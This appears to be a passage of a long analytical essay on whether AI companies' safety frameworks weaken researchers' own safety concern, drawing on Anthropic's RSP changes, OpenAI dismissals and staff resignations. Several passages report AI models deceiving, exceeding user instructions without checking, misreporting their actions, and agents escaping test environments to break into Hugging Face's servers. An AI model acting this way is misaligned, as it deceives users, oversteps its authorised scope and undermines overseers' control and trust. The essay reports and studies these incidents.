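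The early policy left some room for open-ended searching. Anthropic valued having experts attack a model and read its answers, which was less rigorous than other methods but let the experts explore more freely. A separate team looked for weaknesses in the company's tests and raised the possibility that testers had not drawn out everything Claude 3 Opus could do. Because this work was assigned, it isn't evidence that researchers still followed hunches on their own initiative.

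Anthropic had also tried to decide in advance which test results would indicate an intolerable risk, so that commercial pressure would not lead staff to relax the standard later, though it admitted that such limits might be crude. Less than two years later, one of its employees wrote that the limits had created a different pressure.

### What Karnofsky credits to the policy

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He later advised Anthropic on its own policy, joined the company full time in January 2025 and, as GovAI notes, led the development of version 3. When Anthropic released that version in February 2026, he explained his reasons in a long personal post. He had argued for the change for about a year, so he had a reason to dwell on the old policy's faults, but he also had a reason to say that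 such policies can work because he had helped invent them.

Karnofsky's clearest success story is Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get a model past its defences. Anthropic uses classifiers to block those that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky says researchers prioritised this work largely because the policy created pressure to do it, and Anthropic gives a similar account. This is the disciplining effect, because researchers did more of what the policy called for but may have cared about weapons just as much beforehand. Karnofsky concedes that they might have done something equally useful with the time.

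He thinks the policy helped even more by coordinating people across the company. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partner companies ran the same protections. Many of these people were busy and had their own ideas about what was dangerous. The policy made it clear to all of them that the company wanted strong defences, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved.

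Coordination can achieve a lot without anyone caring more. Suppose hypothetically that strong protection requires six teams to do their part, and that each does so with a probability of 70 per cent, independently of the others. All six succeed only about 12 per cent of the time. If a public goal leads each team to give the task higher priority, without changing its opinion about weapons, and this raises each team's probability to 95 per cent, all six succeed about 74 per cent of the time.

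The same behaviour could also involve crowding in. Under conditional cooperation, an engineer who had thought her effort pointless might become willing to help once she knew five other teams were helping. Or she might help only because her manager told her to. Karnofsky's description of what the teams did fits either explanation.

A third benefit came from having to write the reasoning down. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3 and published a report explaining why it thought they met its standard. Karnofsky helped write the report and found that doing so exposed the weakest parts of the company's case. Since then, when someone has proposed changing the classifiers or granting an exemption, colleagues have often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

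Those colleagues may only want to avoid embarrassment, in which case the report has a disciplining effect. But having to give reasons may also make people think about what the classifier is for, and they could come to share its purpose. One way to tell is to see whether they raise the same objection about safeguards that no report covers.

Karnofsky emphasises outside pressure. He thinks the old policy influenced employees mostly because they knew that its goals were public and that the company's leaders supported them. He expects version 3 to work similarly, because missing a goal will embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews. These pressures can produce good safeguards, but they give researchers little reason to look for dangers that the goals don't cover.

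### What he blames on it

Karnofsky's complaint about diverted staff is mainly about how they spent their time. Safety-minded employees do much of the work that a policy creates, so a poor requirement takes them away from what should be their top priorities. For example, the policy led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and especially on limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous security improvements, even though the staff involved were trying to make it safer throughout.

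Karnofsky also warns that people who carry out a safeguard they consider unreasonable may work hard to meet its wording and ignore its spirit. They would have lost faith in that safeguard, but not necessarily in the need to prevent harm. He presents this as a risk and gives no specific example.

The closest Karnofsky comes to describing crowding out is a warning about backlash. He fears that if safety policies impose large burdens for small benefits, many people will come to dislike both the policies and safety in general. An engineer who stopped caring about dangerous models because a pointless rule had annoyed her would be a clear case of crowding out. But Karnofsky is describing a possible backlash, and does not report that any engineer has reacted this way.

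One of Karnofsky's observations concerns motivation at Anthropic. The next level of safeguards would probably have had to protect models against government-backed attackers. He saw no way to achieve that in the roughly two years within which the company might need it, short of pausing development or something close to it. Teams could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement came late. By his account, they lost the urgency and focus they had brought to the earlier level.

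Karnofsky compares this to a five-kilometre run, which he would finish faster if he aimed for a personal record than if he aimed for the world record. The teams seem to have been discouraged rather than resentful, and cognitive evaluation theory predicts that people lose interest in a task when they feel incompetent at it. A more reachable goal would help them more than a gentler tone. Karnofsky doesn't suggest that the teams became less worried about attackers.

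#### The pressure to find that a model is safe

Karnofsky's most serious criticism is that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. The policy would have required the company to pause or slow down if staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards would be ready in time. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls as a result. GovAI also reports the company's argument that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that models had crossed the thresholds.

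A simple model shows how this pressure could affect someone whose concern has not changed. Let p be the probability, in an assessor's view, that a model has crossed the threshold. Let F be the harm she sees in a false alarm and M the harm in missing a real danger. She should declare the threshold crossed if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If she considers a false alarm as bad as a miss, she declares the threshold crossed once she is more than 50 per cent sure. If she considers a false alarm nine times as bad as a miss because it would halt the company's work, she waits until she is more than 90 per cent sure. Although M is the same in both cases, a test that leaves her 60 per cent sure leads her to declare the threshold crossed in the first and say nothing in the second.

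Anthropic's record fits this model. The company activated the ASL-3 safeguards while the evidence of danger was still ambiguous. The safeguards were manageable, so it would lose little if they proved unnecessary. It would have lost far more from an unnecessary pause.

Few of Karnofsky's claims describe a loss of motive:

| What Karnofsky describes | Closest explanation | Evidence of a changed motive |
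|---|---|---|
| Researchers gave priority to jailbreak defences | Disciplining effect | None |
| Busy teams helped once the goal was public | Disciplining effect, possibly crowding in through conditional cooperation | Unclear |
| Staff ask how they would explain a change | Disciplining effect, possibly crowding in | Unclear |
| Safety-minded staff spend their time on compliance | Time displacement | None |
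| People meet the wording of a safeguard they consider unreasonable | Letter compliance | They may have lost faith in that safeguard |
| Costly rules make people dislike safety | Crowding out, if it happens to staff | A prediction, with no case described |
| Teams lost urgency when the goal seemed out of reach | Discouragement | Less drive to reach that goal, no sign of less concern |
| Staff felt pressure to judge models safe | A high cost of false alarms | None |

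The table can't show how common any of these effects were. Karnofsky was also in a poor position to notice crowding out. He worked on the policy full time, and an employee who had stopped looking for unlisted dangers would have had little reason to tell him.

### A promise that critics say Anthropic broke

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but it dropped that language in version 3. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but from the second version on, a footnote also allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors failed to match them.

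Many outsiders had nevertheless believed the commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, although he gives it credit for admitting this in advance. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold Anthropic to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to drop it, but says people should still hold the company accountable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, writes that he never had any faith in the policy and so had no reason to feel betrayed.

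Two Anthropic employees partly agreed with the critics. Sam Bowman said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, but the new commitments still offered transparency that outsiders could check. Drake Thomas wrote that many employees, himself included, had shown poor judgement by making the early commitments sound much more ironclad than they now appear. Such admissions are more credible than praise because they don't flatter the speaker or his employer. Habryka is more critical, arguing that senior employees benefited from the belief that the commitments were ironclad because it made their work at an AI company more acceptable to people who feared AI.

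This dispute is mostly about whether outsiders can trust Anthropic, but it also matters for its staff's motives. Mowshowitz argues that public anger enforced the commitments. If outsiders now expect the company to revise its goals when they become inconvenient, they will be less shocked when it misses one. The embarrassment that Karnofsky relies on would then be a weaker incentive.

Employees may also have learned something about their leaders from the change, since in Bénabou and Tirole's models people infer what an employer believes from the rules it chooses. A researcher who had taken the pause commitment as proof that a bad test result would matter now has less reason to believe that. One who had thought the higher thresholds were unrealistic may be relieved and more inclined to believe the remaining goals. People who had assumed that a firm rule would stop the company in time could become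 more vigilant. No published survey appears to show which reaction was most common.

The way Anthropic made the change may have limited the damage. Thomas says staff could follow early discussion of a similar policy from January 2025, and many could see near-final drafts for at least three months before the release. In Kala and Lyons's trial of online workers, unexplained changes did more harm than explained ones. Anthropic explained this change at length, although staff who could read the drafts may not have been able to change them.

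GovAI's researchers, who don't work for Anthropic, were rather negative at first but became more positive as they studied the details. They concluded that Anthropic did better to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. An employee who knew the old promise was doubtful might agree, since working under a rule that nobody expects the company to obey could make her more cynical than losing the rule.

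### Rules written by people who already cared

These policies differ from most of the rules in the experiments because people who were worried about AI designed them. Karnofsky and METR promoted the idea to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and employees who shared that aim helped write Anthropic's version. According to self-determination theory, people should resent a rule less when it expresses a purpose they already hold and they had a say in it. Consistent with this, the chemists at Eastern University ran surprise inspections of their own laboratories.

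Thomas's reaction to version 3 is a small piece of evidence for this. He thought it was an improvement, but while reading the drafts he felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the original. People don't usually grieve for a rule they feel was imposed on them. He is only one employee, though, and he writes publicly about AI safety, so he probably cared more about the policy than most of his colleagues.

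Sharing a rule's purpose doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the rule sensible. Karnofsky says that the old goals came from abstract views about what would keep risk low, and that he had expected companies to push back if they could not achieve them. For the Frontier Safety Roadmap, the public list of safety goals that accompanies version 3, staff asked who would have to be involved and whether those people thought each goal was feasible. This gives the people who do the work more say, which should make crowding out less likely, but it also lets them choose goals they know they can reach.

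#### Employees who arrived later

The benefits of having helped write a safety policy probably fade as a company grows. Someone who joins Anthropic today finds a policy that other people wrote and have revised many times. She has lost no freedom, so reactance should be weak, but she also has less reason to think of the policy as hers.

The comparison is harder to interpret because the policy may have influenced who joined. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who studies AI risk, accused Anthropic and its staff of overstating how firm the commitments were when recruiting people concerned about safety. Thomas replied that the policy had definitely played some role in recruitment, though he thought that talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. If so, some later employees who joined partly because of the policy may have been as concerned about safety as the people who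 wrote it, and may have taken its promises more literally. They would then have had the most reason for disappointment when the company changed it. A survey of the whole team could miss any resulting loss of concern if other newer employees cared a great deal.

#### When a company's own rule becomes law

Having helped create a safety practice does less to keep researchers from resenting it once it becomes a legal duty. Anthropic says the principles behind voluntary frameworks helped inform the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky has observed that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do. A researcher may therefore be legally required to follow a practice her own team invented.

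A researcher might be pleased that a law makes competitors follow the same safety practice. But many people in the German survey agreed less with a behaviour if the government enforced it. The committee at Eastern University took offence when a lawyer edited its text, and researchers who wrote a safety practice could react the same way if a compliance department rewrote it to satisfy a statute.

### Version 3 in practice

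Karnofsky hoped that version 3 would make honesty easier. Anthropic no longer has to pause if it can't show that it meets a standard, so its Risk Reports can simply describe the risk. In the model above, the new policy lowers F.

The August report supports him in some ways. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic raised its estimate for two of the four kinds of risk it assesses, though neither went above "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of such reports and was wrong, because the company revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose.

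The classifier gap complicates Karnofsky's account of the policy's success, since classifiers are the safeguard he most clearly credits to the policy. The gap may have been an ordinary oversight, which can happen even to people who care a great deal. It could also have occurred because staff stopped checking the safeguard once the company had declared that it met the standard. Anthropic could learn more by finding out whether a required check caught the gap or an employee went looking without being asked.

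#### How fast AI was speeding up research

The August report was less candid about how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. One way to reach the company's threshold for automated research is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into the company's products, and that Anthropic believed its research had sped up significantly but not yet doubled in speed.

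METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of the acceleration just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

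METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a stronger claim from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that the threshold for dramatic acceleration looked already crossed. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects the doubling, so a forecast could be enough.

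The difference between the private and public reports weakens the claim that version 3 of the policy removed the pressure to play down risk. Crossing the threshold no longer implied a pause, yet the public report still made the acceleration sound further from twofold than the private report did. Commercial interests may have contributed to this difference, or the company may have wanted to hide its progress from competitors.

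The staff may also have been honestly uncertain. METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, but Mowshowitz gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

None of these explanations requires anyone at Anthropic to have cared less. Whoever drafted the private version wrote down the possibility that the figure was above two, and the company let METR read it. At least some of the people who did the analysis seem to have remained concerned, though the public received a less informative summary. If researchers repeatedly saw their doubts left out of the public version, they might eventually stop recording them, but one such report doesn't show that this has happened.

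#### Outside reviewers

Version 3 also exposes the company's reasoning to more outside criticism. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that the argument in the February report missed the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automated the research. The August report discussed partial acceleration, though the objection may not have been the reason.

The terms of these reviews have varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. It did neither, and they did not change their conclusions. METR had far more access for the November assessment. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR examined internal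 data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees.

Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the information could help other developers move faster. METR accepts no payment for its work, according to Chan and Huamani, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It therefore has some interest in staying on good terms with them, although the November criticism suggests this did not keep it from speaking out.

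Researchers inside a developer may be more encouraged by a well-informed evaluator who asks why they believe something than by a form to fill in. The Stanford grant applicants seemed to value their panel's comments in this way. Nobody appears to have asked Anthropic's staff whether METR's questions had a similar effect.

#### More monitoring of staff

One part of version 3 could have the opposite effect. For the automated-research threshold, Anthropic has a goal of having "eyes on everything". It plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by employees and models.

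Such monitoring has a safety purpose, since an employee with enough access could steal or misuse a powerful model, and it should feel less personal because it covers everyone. But a researcher who follows hunches may do odd things, such as trying to make a model misbehave or looking through systems that her project doesn't strictly require. If she expects software to flag her and a manager to ask for an explanation, she might keep to the approved tests even though she is as worried as ever. Anthropic could reduce that risk by telling researchers in advance which kinds of exploration are welcome and by having people who understand the work review the flags.

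### Companies with fewer believers

All of this testimony concerns Anthropic, so it may not apply to other companies. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, but their staff may have reacted quite differently because they have different managers and may have had less say in the rules.

Karnofsky doubts that the wording of a policy can do much by itself. He thinks frameworks work mostly through employees who take them seriously, and that other companies then feel pressure to match the visible results. At a company with little interest in reducing risk, he expects a demanding commitment to have almost no effect until it becomes inconvenient, and then to be dropped. He hopes outside pressure could lead such companies to hire people who care, which would raise concern by changing who works there.

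The frameworks offer little support for researchers who raise worries outside the required tests. Stelling and colleagues scored the documents of twelve companies, and eight received 10 per cent or less for risk culture, which concerns the attitudes and habits around risk that a company encourages among its staff. Those eight may have healthy cultures that they never described, but their frameworks contain little instruction to raise such worries and little assurance that anyone will listen.

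Required procedures can also crowd out concern only where people already have it. At a company where almost nobody worried about dangerous models before the framework, required tests could add a good deal of safety work and weaken very few people's motives. The same tests could do more damage at a company with many worried researchers and managers who treat the framework purely as a compliance matter. Accounts from people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who tested models before and after their company's framework arrived, and had no part in writing it, would help show what effect the tests had.

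## Dissent, reporting and departures among AI safety staff

If required procedures had displaced safety concern, staff should raise fewer unprompted worries. In the second half of 2026, people at Anthropic and OpenAI raised many. They signed a petition, publicly agreed with a colleague who had resigned in protest, and told a reporter that their companies' newest models frightened them. Plenty of concern evidently remains at companies with safety frameworks, but it is much harder to tell whether there would be more without those frameworks.

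A worried researcher still has to decide whether to say anything. Suppose she speaks up if

h × q > r

where h is how much preventing the harm matters to her, q is how much speaking up improves the chance of preventing it, and r is what she expects speaking up to cost her. With invented numbers, if h is 100, q is 0.1 and r is 6, she speaks, because 10 is more than 6. She falls silent if h drops to 50, if q drops to 0.05 because her managers ignore bad news, or if r rises to 15 because the company has just dismissed a colleague. Only the drop in h is crowding out, but her colleagues would hear the same silence in all three cases.

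### Worries about unreleased models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

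OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Six days earlier, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had described safeguards at each stage, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had already delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

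These worries go far beyond any list of required tests, and some are about whether the company should build the next model at all. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that procedures have taught staff to notice only the dangers listed on a form. But Mills doesn't say how many employees "many" means, and the people who talk to reporters are probably among the most worried. Two dozen sources could come from a company where most staff share their fears or one where most have stopped thinking about the subject.

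In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies petitioned the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Their signatures are limited evidence of dissent. The petition doesn't criticise any employer, and ordinary employees risked little by signing because Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed.

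Some signatories added personal comments to the petition. Micah Carroll, whose formal safety work at OpenAI involves preparing for misaligned models, expressed a broad worry that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with the pace of development. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement would establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. His reason fits conditional cooperation, since people who know that others are also worried have less reason to think speaking up is pointless.

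### The model OpenAI didn't release

In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised concerns about it during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within the authorised scope of a task and one of reporting the actions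 it had taken.

A formal standard may have made the researchers' concern effective here. An agreed test and an earlier model for comparison allowed a worried tester to point to a result, where otherwise she would have had to persuade a company weeks from a launch to cancel because she was uneasy about the model. In terms of the inequality, the standard raises q. Colleagues who watched the company give up a launch also had reason to expect that their own bad results would count, which is one way a rule could strengthen concern.

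The case has other possible explanations. The standard may have worked without anyone's concern, since a tester who didn't care about safety would have reported the same scores. OpenAI had also revealed in July that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so releasing another model that exceeded its instructions would have put its reputation at serious risk. It is unclear from these reports who argued for cancelling the release, or whether the two evaluations were required or done on someone's own initiative.

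#### Dissent as an assigned task

On the day that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, it also proposed rules for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, the proposal requires a colleague to write a "dissent report" identifying flaws in the safety argument and giving an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The senior leaders who review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. The leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case, and this counts in their performance reviews.

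Requiring dissent should make it easier and more effective. The critic is only doing what the rule requires, so r falls, and the team must answer her, so q rises. But her report no longer shows that she is worried, just as running a required test no longer shows that a researcher is concerned. Her colleagues may also keep their own doubts to themselves because criticism is now her job. OpenAI could check for this by comparing the number of objections from people with no duty to object before and after the rule. OpenAI describes the guidelines as an early version that it expects to revise, so it is too soon for results.

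### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

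OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link this to METR or Hugging Face. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said the three had violated policies more than once and the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". OpenAI has not said publicly what any of the violations were.

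The three gave their side in social media posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*:

- **Korbak** says that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that the company was still developing its policies for such an investigation while the investigation was under way, and that he made every effort to follow them.
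- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. By the letter's account he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, checked with his managers, and coordinated with board members and executives.
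- **Wang** says the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she says its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

All three deny being the source of a press report about how hard it was to monitor one of OpenAI's models, and say the story damaged their own work. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but OpenAI never raised this accusation with them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

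Outsiders can't settle this dispute. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing more sensitive information, and the researchers have an incentive to present their conduct well. The company's remark to NPR suggests that some of the alleged mishandling involved the outside evaluators, which is consistent with what Korbak says he heard. Both sides could be partly right, because a researcher may break a confidentiality rule out of alarm about a model.

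#### Weaker concern and costlier speech

Procedures had not made these three people care less about safety on either account. OpenAI accuses them of being careless with information, not with safety. A rule on information, like the one in this episode, can silence people without reducing their concern.

Developers need rules of this kind because details of an unreleased model could help a competitor or an attacker, and a company that expects leaks will show its staff and outside evaluators less. But the risk to a researcher depends on how clear the rule is as well as how strict. If losing her job counts as a loss of 100 on the scale used earlier, an r of 6 means she puts the chance of dismissal at 6 per cent, and an r of 15 puts it at 15 per cent. A precise rule could forbid many conversations and still bring that chance close to zero for the ones it allows. With a vague rule she has to guess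 what is allowed, and it is safest to say nothing. To spare employees this guesswork, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how they may work with outside safety organisations.

Although weaker concern and costlier speech both produce silence, they should differ in other ways:

| | If concern has weakened | If concern is costly to voice |
|---|---|---|
| Hunches she can follow privately | She follows fewer | She follows as many but writes less down |
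| A trusted anonymous channel | Makes little difference | Brings in more reports |
| After she leaves the company | She has little to add | She may say what she held back |
| What would help | A say in the rules and reasons for them | Clear limits on sharing and protection from retaliation |

Korbak and colleagues say that the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to speak, and Wang warned those coworkers that they could be next. Seven weeks later, Mills quoted an unnamed researcher on the dangers of smarter models. The anonymity is consistent with speaking having become risky, but reporters relied on anonymous sources at AI companies long before October.

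If reporting a concern is hard or risky, researchers might also become less concerned over time. Bénabou and Tirole propose that people infer their own motives from what they have done. If so, a researcher who has kept quiet about several worrying results might come to believe that she wasn't very worried about them.

### Official ways to report a concern

Staff asked for protected channels two years before these dismissals. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control future AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". That month OpenAI also stopped threatening to take away the vested shares of departing employees who refused to sign agreements not to criticise it. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for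 an anonymous way to raise concerns and an end to retaliation. Six of them withheld their names.

Company frameworks now offer some ways to report concerns. Anthropic's 2024 policy promised staff a way to notify the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously of possible breaches, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers employees to a separate policy on raising concerns. These channels suit a complaint that someone skipped a required test. A researcher with a hunch about a danger the framework doesn't cover may not think the channel is meant for it, because no rule has been broken.

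California's SB 53 requires large developers to have an internal process for anonymous reports, send each person who makes a report monthly updates on it, and pass the reports to their officers and directors every quarter. Developers may not retaliate against covered employees who take certain concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act on them. The monthly updates may matter for motivation. In a Kenyan experiment, herders' work improved when they could see someone checking it, and a researcher who hears that somebody is investigating her report has some reason to write another.

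The protection is narrow, though. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out an engineer who trains models and notices something odd. The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Early hunches rarely meet that standard. The statute's list of recipients for protected reports also omits journalists and outside evaluators such as METR.

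The EU's Code of Practice deals with attitudes more directly. It asks companies that sign it to promote a healthy risk culture, which most developers' own frameworks barely covered in 2025. Its examples include leaders who model that culture, staff who can challenge decisions about risk, and risk assessors who are independent enough to be unbiased. It also lists telling staff every year about the whistleblower policy, not retaliating against those who use it, reporting channels that people actively use, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

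Surveys of that kind, repeated each year with the same questions, would come closest to measuring safety concern directly. No developer appears to have published one for 2025 or 2026, or to have said how many reports its internal channels receive. From January 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymised totals of the reports that office receives, but these totals will cover only cases that employees took outside the company.

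Even reliable figures on reporting would be hard to interpret. A team that files no reports might have no concerns, might be afraid to file, or might have a manager who fixes problems as soon as someone mentions them. A rise from five reports to 20 could mean that the models are more dangerous, that staff care more, or that they have started to trust the reporting channel.

### Departures and missing comparisons

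In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon worked on how to train models. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

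Coxon's complaint was about competition, not procedures, but he also thought that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks well. If safety frameworks steadily wore down concern, one might expect the opposite, since Anthropic has had one for longer than any other developer. However, this is one man's impression of two workplaces, and Anthropic has long attracted people who were already worried.

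Two Anthropic employees supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing models, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff have often worked under the procedures the longest, so his remark is slight evidence against crowding out. But they also know more about unreleased models and can probably speak with less fear for their jobs.

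A resignation like Coxon's makes concern more visible to the public while removing some of it from the company. In a team of 20, eight people might be very worried. If three of them leave and the company replaces them with people who aren't, the worried share falls from 40 per cent to 25 per cent, even though nobody has become less worried. Dismissals can have the same effect. A newspaper reader who saw three dramatic departures might think that concern at the company was growing.

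The models also changed during these years. By the summer of 2026, agents at both companies had broken out of tests and into real computer systems, which would alarm even staff who had become less sensitive to danger. The companies could therefore hear more dissent every year even if crowding out were substantial. For example, if the danger doubled while staff became a quarter less responsive to any given level of it, they would still raise 50% more concerns (2 × 0.75 = 1.5).

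To detect whether required procedures displace researchers' own concern, someone would need to know how staff at these companies would have reacted to the same models without a framework, or at least how they reacted to earlier ones. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, taken before any of the frameworks existed, in which the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when asked about losing control of AI. The respondents were machine learning researchers in general, so comparing them with Hubinger would mostly show how the field differs from someone who leads alignment research at Anthropic.

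This evidence on dissent, reporting and departures leaves out the researchers whom crowding out would affect most. Such a researcher completes the required tests but no longer follows her hunches. She has no particular worry to report, so she has no reason to call a journalist or resign.
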